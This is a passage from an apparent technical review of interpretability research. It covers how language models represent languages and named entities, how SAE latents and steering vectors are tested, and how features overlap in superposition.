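A prompt that asks for a French translation of "The house is small" has English as its input language and French as its output language. The script is Latin in both, and the concept of a small house is shared between the languages. On an ordinary French web page, the input and the predicted output are both French, so subtracting the average English vector from the average French one gives a direction that mixes input language with output language. The proportions of the mixture may depend on the layer. According to the research summarized in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026), information about the input language is most distinct in early layers and information about the output language in late ones, with more language-neutral representations in between.

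A unit that seems to detect a language may instead detect its script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) tested this by rewriting text from languages with other scripts in Latin letters, which leaves the words and sentence structure unchanged. A unit that detects Hindi should respond to it in either script. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the neurons and SAE latents associated with a language in its own script overlapped little with those for the romanized version, and the romanized version shared almost none with English. So many of these units don't detect a language independently of its script, but they don't simply detect the Latin alphabet either. However, automatic romanization can produce spellings that the model has rarely seen, so it may not recognize the language at all. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) found that linear probes could barely distinguish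 native from romanized versions of the same sentences in early layers, but could do so almost perfectly in later ones.

A direction for one language can also partly represent related languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) computed a vector for each language by subtracting the average for all the others. The vectors for Romance languages resembled each other, as did those for Germanic languages, and all the families shared a common component. Computing the vector against English alone has a different drawback. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) distinguishes a language, such as French, from a contrast between two languages, such as English to French. A vector from English to French includes both what the model does less of when it switches from English and what it does more of in French.

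### A French neuron and an Arabic-script latent

Two studies from 2023 ran several of these tests on single units. Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes that could read only a few neurons, or just one. To look for neurons that detect a natural language, they averaged each neuron's activation over a passage from the European Parliament. A neuron that responds only to French nouns would also have a higher average on French passages, so they then recorded activations on every token. They found a neuron that was active almost only in French text.

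Setting this kind of neuron to 0 raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, setting one neuron to 0 raised the loss by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smallest, so it probably represents French in many places. A small effect from setting one neuron to 0 is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use that neuron.

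The French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French. Gurnee and colleagues still think it is probably a neuron for French, but say this is very hard to prove, partly because a neuron may respond to something too rare to show up in a sample. A good score can also be misleading. Another of their neurons had an F1 score above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings.

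Bricken and colleagues tested an SAE latent for Arabic script in more detail. Of the tokens it fired on, 81% were in Arabic script, about 600 times the share in the training text. The proportion rose from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for the strongest. The latent was less sensitive than specific, missing some Arabic tokens such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), on which another latent fired instead.

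When Bricken and colleagues removed the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. They also prompted the model with the numbers 1 to 10 and fixed the latent at its highest value, which changed the continuation in the way the latent's description suggested. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so the latent wasn't a copy of a neuron. An SAE trained on a second model had a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of this latent.

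But the latent also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the Arabic script. A researcher who had tested it only on Arabic, English and Russian would have called it a latent for the Arabic language, and every other result would have seemed consistent with that label.

### LangFIR: remove whatever also fires on noise

In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) search for latents specific to one language. Many latents fire in every Portuguese sentence, but most of them respond to punctuation, spaces or other things that occur in any text. One such latent in Llama 3.1 8B fires on 88% of all tokens. Researchers usually filter these out by comparing with text in other languages, ideally translations. LangFIR compares with random tokens instead, so it needs text in only one language.

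The method has four steps:

1. Collect about 100 sentences in the target language. For each one, make a sequence of similar length by drawing tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.
2. Run both through the model, pass the activation vectors at one layer through an SAE, and average each latent's activation over each sequence.
3. List the latents with an average above 0 in every sentence, and do the same for the random sequences. (A looser version accepts latents that are active in 80 or 90% of them.)
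4. Remove from the sentence list every latent that is also on the random list.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between the two lists approached 100%, typically leaving fewer than five latents per language. Such a large overlap is not very surprising, because a latent's average is above 0 if it fires on even one token in the sequence, so step 3 keeps every latent that responds to something almost any sequence contains. The counts stabilized after about 100 sentences.

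When Wong and colleagues skipped the filter and steered with all the latents on the sentence list, the share of outputs in the right language fell by a factor of about 18. Filtering with text in other languages worked slightly better than filtering with random tokens in all three models they tried, so the main advantage of random tokens is that they take no effort to collect.

Wong and colleagues then examined the latents for Portuguese, German, Polish, Chinese and English. For every language except English, one latent was much more active than the rest and stayed near 0 on the other four languages. They then used directional ablation to remove the directions of the top two latents at one layer, and measured the change in loss on 100 new texts per language. Removing the Portuguese directions substantially raised the loss on Portuguese and hardly changed it on the other languages. German,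 Polish and Chinese showed the same pattern. The effects were generally larger in later layers, though the late-layer effect was weaker for Chinese.

This is good evidence that the model uses the direction. If the ablation had just damaged the model in general, the loss would have risen on every language. Script can't explain the results for Portuguese, German and Polish, since all three use the Latin alphabet, although a latent could still respond to the special letters each language adds to it.

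The choice of languages is the weak point. None of the other four is a Romance language, so a latent for Romance languages in general would also have looked specific to Portuguese. The steering results are evidence against this, because LangFIR steered Llama toward both Spanish and Portuguese with reasonable success, which it couldn't have done with the same latent for both. An ablation test on Spanish text would settle the question more directly.

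Other studies also find that a few latents per language are enough. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) measured how often each latent fires in 15 languages and kept those that fire mostly in one. They kept 540 of about two million latents in Llama 3.2 1B, an average of just over two per language in each of the 16 layers. Suppressing a language's latents made the model worse mainly at that language. Counting which latents fired also identified the language of texts from a separate dataset about as well as fastText, a standard language classifier. LangFIR's tests of its latents don't cover new text or a serious baseline.

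Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, switched the output of Gemma 2 models from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French in up to 90% of cases by changing a single latent. That figure is the best result across many layers and latents, and typical results were lower.

### The best classifier is not the best steering vector

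Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, compared ways of controlling the output language on 70 questions in 32 languages. Their score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of two results, how often the answer is in the target language and how relevant it is to the question. It is low if either one is low. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, some of the scores were:

| Method | Average | English | Greek | Georgian |
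|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 84.5 | 95.9 | 88.4 | 32.9 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 98.8 | 87.1 | 27.4 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 7.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 | 95.7 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Difference of means between SAE latents | 42.3 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 6.2 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 23.6 | 51.3 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Principal components (PCA) | 15.1 | 11.0 | 15.5 | 11.8 |

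From layer 14 on, linear probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy, yet steering with their directions scored only 48.6. The probes may have tilted away from the language directions, as the probe in the invented French model tilted away from the French direction to avoid variation in formality. LDA tilts its direction similarly because it too corrects for variation within each language. High accuracy also does little to narrow down the direction, because many directions can separate groups of vectors that lie far apart.

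These results don't show that the difference of means is the best method in general. It did badly for several languages with little training text, such as Georgian, where a plain instruction worked much better. Gurgurov and colleagues also used 10 million tokens per language for the difference of means but only 100,000 for LDA, and SAEs were available for only five layers. In Wong and colleagues' translation test on the base version of the same model, which used a different scale, LDA scored 22.7 and the difference of means scored 22.2.

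On average, LangFIR steers only slightly better than the difference of means. Its translation score, which combines the share of outputs in the right language with their quality, averaged 21.8 over three models, against 20.5 for the difference of means and 30.8 for an explicit instruction. For Dutch in Llama, LangFIR scored only 2.7, against 23.7 for the difference of means. In a second test, the model read an English passage and had to answer questions about it in another language. LangFIR scored 19.4 and the difference of means 18.9, but the instruction fell to 10.8 because the model usually kept writing English. These results suggest that the few latents that survive the filter contain most of the information needed to steer the output language.

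The result for PCA also needs careful interpretation, because two studies use the name for different methods. Gurgurov and colleagues find the directions in which the vectors for one language vary most, without comparing them with vectors for other languages, and strengthen the part of the current vector that lies along those directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) instead pools vectors from two languages and picks the principal component that best separates them. In Qwen 3.5-2B, changes along this direction turned English output into Chinese 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for changes of matching size made with a method closely related to the difference of means.

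Srivastav's controls are more informative than the ranking about whether the model uses the direction. In one setting, steering that model toward Chinese made 99.4% of the characters in its output Chinese. A random change of the same size gave 2.7%, so the switch depended on the direction and not just on disturbing the model. Counting characters measures script rather than language, but Srivastav also steered between English and Spanish, which share a script, and found settings that worked from each language to the other.

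The share of Chinese characters doesn't show whether the text makes sense, so Srivastav also gave the model 200 multiple-choice science questions:

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 92.0% |
| Instruction to use Chinese | 70.5% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% |

With moderate steering, most of the lost accuracy came from answers in the wrong format. Among answers in a valid format, 92.5% were correct, so the model evidently kept its knowledge when it changed language. With strong steering, the model never gave a valid answer, even though this setting would have ranked best of the four if judged only by the script of its output.

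### Why English is different

Wong and colleagues' tests found little evidence of latents specific to English. The filter left fewer latents for English than for other languages, the top one was barely active on English text, and removing the top two hardly changed the loss in most layers. Yet the model represents English well enough to write it, and in Gurgurov and colleagues' comparison, steering toward English worked almost perfectly with either the difference of means or a set of language-specific neurons.

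Wong and colleagues suggest that general concepts are entangled with English because the models learned mostly from English text. The information that distinguishes English would then be spread over many latents that also have other functions. Two other results fit this. In two of Wong and colleagues' three models, ordinary English sentences worked about as well as random tokens as a filter, so English text seems to activate much the same general latents as noise. Andrylie and colleagues did find latents that fire mostly on English, but the automatic descriptions of two of them mention conversational fragments, dates, conjunctions and proper nouns, which sound like properties of writing in general.

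Another possibility is that English is the default. A model could have a direction for Portuguese and one for Polish, and write English whenever no such direction is active. It would then need no direction for English, so there would be none to ablate. Srivastav's results are compatible with this. In all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English, steering toward English worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of outputs passed when the target was English and 6.6% when it was Chinese. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither target language had a consistent advantage.

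Srivastav also removed the Chinese–English direction at the last layer of the 2B model, and the share of Chinese characters fell from 89% to 18%. The ablation sets the reading along this direction to the average over both languages, rather than to 0. That average lies halfway between the two languages, so for a typical Chinese vector, the ablation is the same as steering halfway toward English. The drop therefore may not mean that the model falls back on English when the direction is missing. Srivastav thinks the model represents language more broadly, and does not take the result as proof that Chinese depends on this one direction.

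The filter may also partly explain why so few latents are left. Much of Llama's vocabulary consists of English words and pieces of them, so random sequences contain a good deal of English. A latent that responds to individual English words would fire on those sequences too, and LangFIR would discard it. This doesn't explain why it is so easy to steer the model into English.

These explanations differ on what it means for language to be separable from content. In texts, the two are clearly separable, since almost any sentence can be written in English or Portuguese. The ablations suggest that the model also separates Portuguese to a useful degree, because removing two directions makes it worse at Portuguese but not at other languages. *When Less Language is More* (2025) reports that removing language-specific components from the activations improves reasoning in several languages. But if general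 concepts are entangled with English, no small set of directions will remove English and leave the concepts intact. If English is instead the model's default, it is separable only as the absence of other languages.

Decoding can't distinguish these cases, because a probe separates English from Portuguese well in all of them. The probe only needs the activations for the two languages to differ, and a direction for Portuguese makes them differ whether or not English has a direction too.

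## What does an entity's direction stand for? The case of named entities

Texts come in at most a few thousand languages, but they can name millions of people, places and works. A model may also represent several things about one name. For "Jordan" in a sentence about basketball, the model could represent that the word is a name, that it names a person and not a country, that the person is Michael Jordan, and that the model has facts about him. These tend to occur together for famous names, so a direction that seems to stand for Michael Jordan may stand for something much less specific.

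### Which words form a name?

*ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025) trains a small probe to find the stretches of text that refer to something. The probe projects each token's activation vector into a small subspace and takes the cosine between pairs of projected vectors, so that "Eiffel" and "Tower" should match but "Tower" and "opened" should not. It combines these cosines with a linear function of the activation vectors for the stretch's last token and the token after it.

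At layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B, the probe found 93% of the names labelled in 13 datasets. Only 23% of what it marked was labelled, but the datasets label only certain types of name. Morand and colleagues had a language model judge the probe's output, corrected the result with human checks, and estimated that about 90% of the output was right. The language model used Wikipedia's broad definition of an entity, and the probe also detects general terms such as "philosopher", so it finds things one could write an article about, not just names.

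The probe worked almost as well on the output of the first layer, which is plausible because capital letters and familiar word pairs identify many names. Probes trained on different models also agreed closely on where names begin and end. But these results only concern decoding, and much of the score depends on comparing two tokens, which can't be done with a single direction.

### What type of thing does it name?

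Morand and colleagues added a classifier that sorts names into types, taking the vectors of a name's first and last tokens as input. With Llama 3.2 1B, the whole system had an F1 score of 0.85 on news text and 0.67 on biomedical text. These scores are weak evidence about the model's own categories, because the classifier is nonlinear, has millions of parameters, and learns whatever types each dataset uses.

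In the smallest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent fires on popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. Another fires on transport infrastructure, including ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Holding the transport latent at five times its maximum activation made Sonnet mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. Neither category matches a standard type such as "location", which suggests that a classifier trained on standard types may miss categories the model uses.

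### Which individual is it?

Entities can share a name or have several names. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used about 160,000 sentences to test whether the vectors for each entity form a separate cluster. A model processes text from left to right, and the clue to which entity is meant often comes after the name. They therefore repeated each sentence in the input and used the vectors from the name's second occurrence.

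In Llama-2 7B, the clusters matched the entities with an F1 score of 0.90 in a subspace of 20 dimensions, 3% below the score in all 4,096. The country of Georgia and the US state were mixed together in the initial word vectors but were clearly separate by layer 8. Entities known by very different names were harder to cluster. For a Basque basketball team known as both Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, the score was 0.5. The model's answers about such entities were also less consistent. When Sakata and colleagues asked when an organization was founded or where it had its headquarters, the model's most common answer made up 71% of its answers if the organization's names were similar and 39% if they were very different.

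The result for the 20 dimensions calls for some caution because Sakata and colleagues chose them with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels, but did not apply the same step to the random vectors in their comparison. Separate support comes from an intervention in which they inserted the vector for a name such as San Diego into a question asking whether it referred to San Diego or San Francisco. Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

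Most names have more than one token, and researchers usually assume that the vector at the last one represents the whole name. To test this, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, took the vector at "tower" in "Eiffel tower" and fed it back to the model in place of an input word. They added one learned vector that prompts the model to write out the name. These are the shares of exact matches for Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters:

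| What the model receives | Names | Random three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| The last token's vector from a middle layer | 64% | 9% |
| The same, plus the original text | 93% | 19% |

The last token's initial vector, before any layer has processed it, gave 33% for names, because some endings allow only one likely beginning. The middle layers add about 31 percentage points. A name's frequency in typical training text mattered more than its number of tokens. For rarer names, the last token's vector often doesn't contain the whole name, but the model can still find the name in the text and copy it. The low scores for random sequences, even with the text available, suggest that the model handles names as units.

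This experiment tests for the spelling of a name more than for which entity the name refers to. Writing "New York City" from the vector for "NYC" counts as a failure, but writing "Georgia" would count as a success for either the country or the U.S. state. Both studies are needed to support the claim that a vector in the early or middle layers often identifies an individual and also how the text named it.

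### Does the model know anything about it?

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for SAE latents that distinguish names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

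For each latent, they measured how often it fired on the last token of known and of unknown names, and took the difference. A latent that fires on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8 for players. To find latents that work for every type of entity, they ranked them by their lowest score across the four types. They excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The best latent for unknown names fired on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

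Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-name direction made it decline to answer almost every time. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example made the model invent a birthplace or similar detail for a player who doesn't exist. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. They used steering with random latents as a control. The unknown-name direction therefore affected refusals both when added and when removed, although the steering was strong, at about twice the length of the activation vector. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

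A likely mechanism involves attention heads in later layers that retrieve facts from the last token of a name. These heads attend to the token more when the name is known. Adding the unknown-name direction at that token reduced this attention even for well-known names. The SAEs were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, so chat training seems to have adapted an existing signal for refusal.

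Later work suggests that "knows" is too strong a word for this signal. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. Linear probes separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly in all four. But the smallest model answered correctly every time for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for about 19. (A more lenient grader raised these numbers to 6 and 33.) The models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes, including the invented ones. A model can evidently recognize a name without having reliable facts about it, and without using that recognition to decide whether to answer.

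Familiarity may also be a matter of degree. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, used 1,200 real Polish names, sorted by how often people view their Wikipedia pages, and 240 invented ones. In models trained extensively on Polish, the probe's score rose with a name's popularity, with average correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the average correlation was at most 0.11, though these models still distinguished real names from invented ones.

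In Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the models that refused by itself, Brzezinka steered along a single familiarity direction at one layer. Steering one way raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to 0%. This confirms the causal role of familiarity in a newer model. It also suggests that Ferrando and colleagues' two latents represent a single direction that runs from unfamiliar to familiar. An SAE needs two latents to cover such a direction because a latent's activation can't be negative.

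### The fuzzy edges of the Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known latent for a single entity is the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge. It was the most active latent, on average, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also activates more weakly on references to other things, including other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

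Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations. The strength of the activation may represent the model's confidence that the text is about the bridge, or how closely something is related to it. The SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly. Other features with overlapping directions may interfere, or the label "Golden Gate Bridge" may be slightly wrong.

The directions of other latents show a similar gradient. Those closest to the bridge latent's direction include the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, elsewhere in California, are further away, and those for tourist regions such as the Isle of Skye are further still. The number of latents for San Francisco itself increases with the size of the SAE, from one in the smallest to two in the next and eleven in the largest.

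When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge latent at ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows the direction affects the output in a way that fits its label. But an activation that strong never occurs in ordinary text, so the experiment provides little evidence about what weak activations do, or whether the model could answer a question about the bridge without this direction.

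### A direction of its own or a sum of attributes?

The gradient could mean that the bridge has no direction of its own and is the sum of attributes such as "bridge", "San Francisco" and "landmark". Suppose, for example, that "tower", "Paris" and "landmark" are directions at right angles, and the model represents the Eiffel Tower as their sum, (1, 1, 1). A latent that points the same way has the direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), and its dot product with the Eiffel Tower is 1.73. The dot product is 1.15 for the Louvre, which shares "Paris" and "landmark", and for Tokyo Tower, which shares "tower" and "landmark". It is 0.58 for a water tower in Ohio, which shares only "tower". With a threshold of 1.5, the latent fires only on the Eiffel Tower, so it seems to represent that one entity. With a threshold of 1, it also fires on the Louvre and Tokyo Tower, but more weakly, which gives a gradient like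 the bridge latent's.

The two accounts make different predictions:

| Test | If the entity has its own direction | If it is a sum of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the direction on similar entities | Close to 0 | Higher with each shared attribute |
| Compare two entities with the same attributes | The vectors differ | The vectors are the same |
| Remove "Paris" from the Eiffel Tower's vector | Still the Eiffel Tower, perhaps with its location missing | Some famous tower |
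| Add "tower", "Paris" and "landmark" together | A famous tower in Paris | The Eiffel Tower |

SAE training can produce the bridge latent's result on the first test, which seems to favor a sum, even when an entity has its own direction. The San Francisco feature is present whenever the bridge is, so the sparsity penalty encourages the bridge latent to absorb the San Francisco direction, much as the latent for "short" absorbed "starts with S". The latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio would absorb it too, which would bring all three close together. An SAE can also make a sum look like an entity's own direction by merging separate attributes into one latent, as with "blue square".

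Experiments on the activation vectors themselves give better evidence. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski used 50 landmarks to fit a linear formula that turns a landmark's vector into its country's vector. On other landmarks, the formula's output gave the country's exact name 74% of the time. The formula could not work on new landmarks if each landmark had only a direction of its own, unrelated to the others, so the vectors of landmarks in the same country must have something in common.

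But an entity's direction probably encodes more than shared attributes. Phi-2 could often write out a full name from one vector, and attributes like "landmark" and "Paris" aren't enough to work out the spelling of "Eiffel". A sum of attributes could include some for spelling, but information about spelling seems partly separate from information about the entity. When Morand and colleagues averaged the vectors of a name's tokens, or passed them through a linear map trained to help regenerate the name, they recovered more names but fewer relations, such as a landmark's country.

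A model can also infer an entity from its attributes without representing the two as the same thing. In the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the vector at "landmark" still regenerated as "landmark" at layer 26 of Phi-2, and became "Eiffel Tower" only at layer 32, the last. If the vector for the Eiffel Tower were the sum of its attributes, we would expect "Eiffel Tower" to appear as soon as all the attributes were present. The late change looks more like an inference about what comes next, though this is a single example.

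Most plausibly, an entity's vector combines something specific to that entity with attributes the entity shares with others. Different parts of the model could then use different components of the vector, as with Bushnaq's elephants. None of these studies included the third test in the table, which would show whether the vector still represents the entity after an attribute is removed.

A model may have to represent a rare entity mostly through its attributes. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. So a model may still represent an entity that has no latent of its own, such as the London boroughs missing from their largest SAE.

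### Which attribute belongs to which entity?

A sum of vectors can be ambiguous when it has to describe two entities. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whichever animal is on top. A sum also doesn't show which attributes belong to which entity. The sum of "tower", "Paris", "amphitheater" and "Rome" fits the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but it fits a tower in Rome and an amphitheater in Paris equally well.

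Giving each entity its own direction would solve this for facts that the model learned in training. The vector would contain "Eiffel Tower" plus "Colosseum", and the weights could supply the right city for each. It wouldn't help with facts that are new in the prompt. If the prompt says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, the sum of all four directions is the same as it would be if they swapped cities.

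A transformer can avoid some of this confusion because it has a separate vector for every token, so it can keep Alice's attributes in the vector at "Alice" and Bob's in the vector at "Bob". But to answer a question, it has to combine information at the last token and select which attribute to retrieve.

One solution that Wattenberg and Viégas describe is to give each role its own "slot". If x is the animal on top and y the one underneath, the model stores

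r = Ax + By

where A and B are two different fixed matrices. Suppose the duck is (1, 0, 0, 0), the capybara is (0, 1, 0, 0), A changes nothing, and B moves the first two entries to the last two places. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0). The slots don't need separate coordinates. In high dimensions, random matrices of a suitable kind make the directions for the two slots nearly perpendicular, though twice as many directions now share the space and interference increases. Attention heads do something similar when they copy information from another token, since each head multiplies it by its own matrix.

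With slots, "duck" has two directions, one for each role. An SAE would probably find both and list them as two latents. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. Echo features could explain why a direction that is good for reading is sometimes poor for steering. A probe may find the direction for "the previous word was toxic", while the model's next word depends more on the direction for "this word is toxic". Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a conjecture, and one could test it by checking whether a single matrix maps many latents onto their apparent duplicates.

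Another solution uses labels, as a database does. In work by Feng and Steinhardt that Wattenberg and Viégas discuss, certain dimensions of the activation vector act as an identifier. "Alice" and "Paris" have similar values there, "Bob" and "Rome" share different ones, and the model uses these values to match each pair. The values can be arbitrary as long as the two pairs differ. Neither a probe trained on many texts nor an SAE would find a fixed meaning in them, even though changing them could change the answer. Real models seem to combine several methods. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models use three signals to retrieve the right entity. One is based on the entity's position in the text, one is based on the word paired with it, and one points to the entity itself. The first two mattered in layers 12 to 19 and the third in layers 6 to 12, so a direction that identifies an entity's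 partner at one depth may not do so at another.

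## Does the overlap lie in the network, in the concepts or in the tools?

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz have overlapping directions. One possible reason is that the network packs unrelated features together because it has too few dimensions. If so, features that rarely occur together should overlap most, because their overlap causes the fewest errors, and the overlap should shrink in wider models.

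The overlap could instead come from the concepts, since both landmarks are in San Francisco. We would then expect features to overlap when their concepts often occur together or when one concept includes the other. The measuring tool could also create the overlap, since an SAE may absorb the San Francisco direction into both latents. This overlap should change if we use a different tool, and some of it might appear even in an untrained network. More than one of these explanations may be true, and different pairs of features may overlap for different reasons.

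### When overlap helps

The toy model that produced the pentagon had mostly independent features, but words in real text are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text. Each input is a list of 10,000 entries, one per common word. An entry is 1 if its word appears in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. The network compresses the list into at most about 1,000 numbers and is trained to rebuild the list from them. The correlations between features are realistic, and the researchers know in advance what the features are.

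The reading for word i, before the bias and the ReLU, has two parts:

reading = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The first part comes from the word itself, and the sum is the interference from all the other words. In the toy model, interference was noise for the ReLU to remove, but when words are correlated, it can be evidence that the word is present.

Suppose two words always appear together and the network has one dimension for both. The toy model's solution, W = (1, −1), fails whenever both words are active, so here it would fail every time they appear. With W = (0.71, 0.71), the compressed value is 1.41 when both words appear, and each reading is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which is correct. Half of each reading comes from the other word, but if one word appeared alone, both readings would be 0.5 instead of 1 and 0.

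This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squares of its two weights add up to 1, compared with 2 for the opposite pair. In general, the sum of squared weights is roughly the number of features if the network filters out interference, but only the number of dimensions if it uses correlations. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favors using correlations, which works well when a few underlying patterns account for most of the variation in which words appear.

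The arrangement of features also depends on the number of dimensions. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features, correlated as if around a circle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the original toy model. With 12 dimensions, it put them all at right angles.

On the Wikipedia text, a network with 200 dimensions grouped words by meaning, such as sports and proper names. The groups were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The months formed a circle, as in the word embeddings that Karkada and colleagues studied. "Christmas" lay near "December", so "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". When all the months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled out.

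Words about the Beatles show both kinds of interference. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In 81% of the real passages that contained the word, the other words improved the reconstruction. In passages with similar words but no "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU kept the output low.

Overlap helps when related words appear together and hurts when one appears without the other. Most words still needed the ReLU. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough, by a fairly loose standard, for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

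A network that only has to rebuild lists of words benefits unusually strongly from using information about which words occur together. A language model also has to predict the next token, and the difference between "Beatles" and "a passage about the Beatles" can matter for that prediction. Still, the result fits the idea that the Golden Gate Bridge latent's weak activations on related landmarks are partial evidence for the bridge rather than errors.

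Meaningful arrangements can also arise without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once. The network learned a map, from which linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities they had not been trained on. When the researchers removed the coordinates from the activations, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 22%. The map exists because the network computes with coordinates, not because neighboring cities occur together more often. Comparing an arrangement with co-occurrence counts can therefore help show where it came from.

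### Mammals contain animals

In later work on hierarchies of concepts, Park and colleagues claimed that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to "animal". For example, if "animal" is (1, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 1), the step is (0, 1). The two concepts still have a cosine of 0.71, because every mammal is an animal and the vector for "mammal" includes the one for "animal". On this account, extra dimensions would not remove the overlap, whereas the overlap between correlated words disappeared once Prieto and colleagues' networks had enough dimensions.

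The evidence for the claim is weaker than it looks. Park and colleagues compared the result with what happens when a random vector r takes the place of "animal". Lee and colleagues object that in high dimensions the dot product of "mammal" and r is close to 0, so

(mammal − r) · r ≈ −|r|²

This can't be 0 unless r is 0. The random vector therefore fails the test whether or not the model represents hierarchies, so the contrast with it is weak evidence that the model does.

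High dimensions can also make right angles almost automatic. If the vectors for a set of words are linearly independent, as is typical when there are fewer words than dimensions, then some nonzero vector a has the same dot product, |a|², with each of them. The average of any subset also has that dot product with a, so the step from a to that average is at right angles to a. This holds for a random set of words as well as for a real category such as animals. A convincing test would have to compute the vectors from some words, check the angles on others, and find that real categories do better than random sets.

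### Stray connections in a one-layer transformer

The most direct evidence for packing comes from the weights of a small language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that Anthropic trained on English text and code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

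Turner and colleagues looked at virtual weights, which measure the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. For instance, the virtual weight from the current token to a possible next token is the dot product of the first token's embedding with the second's unembedding vector. There are about 16.8 million such pairs, but the two sets of vectors contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each virtual weight separately. Some pairs get a large weight only because of the weights that other pairs need. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

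In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the token "IN" comes just before "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Attention gives its highest score to "ely", and the MLP block gives its highest to "ATION". All three tokens are wrong, but "E" ranks first overall because every path gives it a fairly high score.

To separate such connections from useful ones, Turner and colleagues gave weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that acts directly on a next token with probability p, it is

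effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

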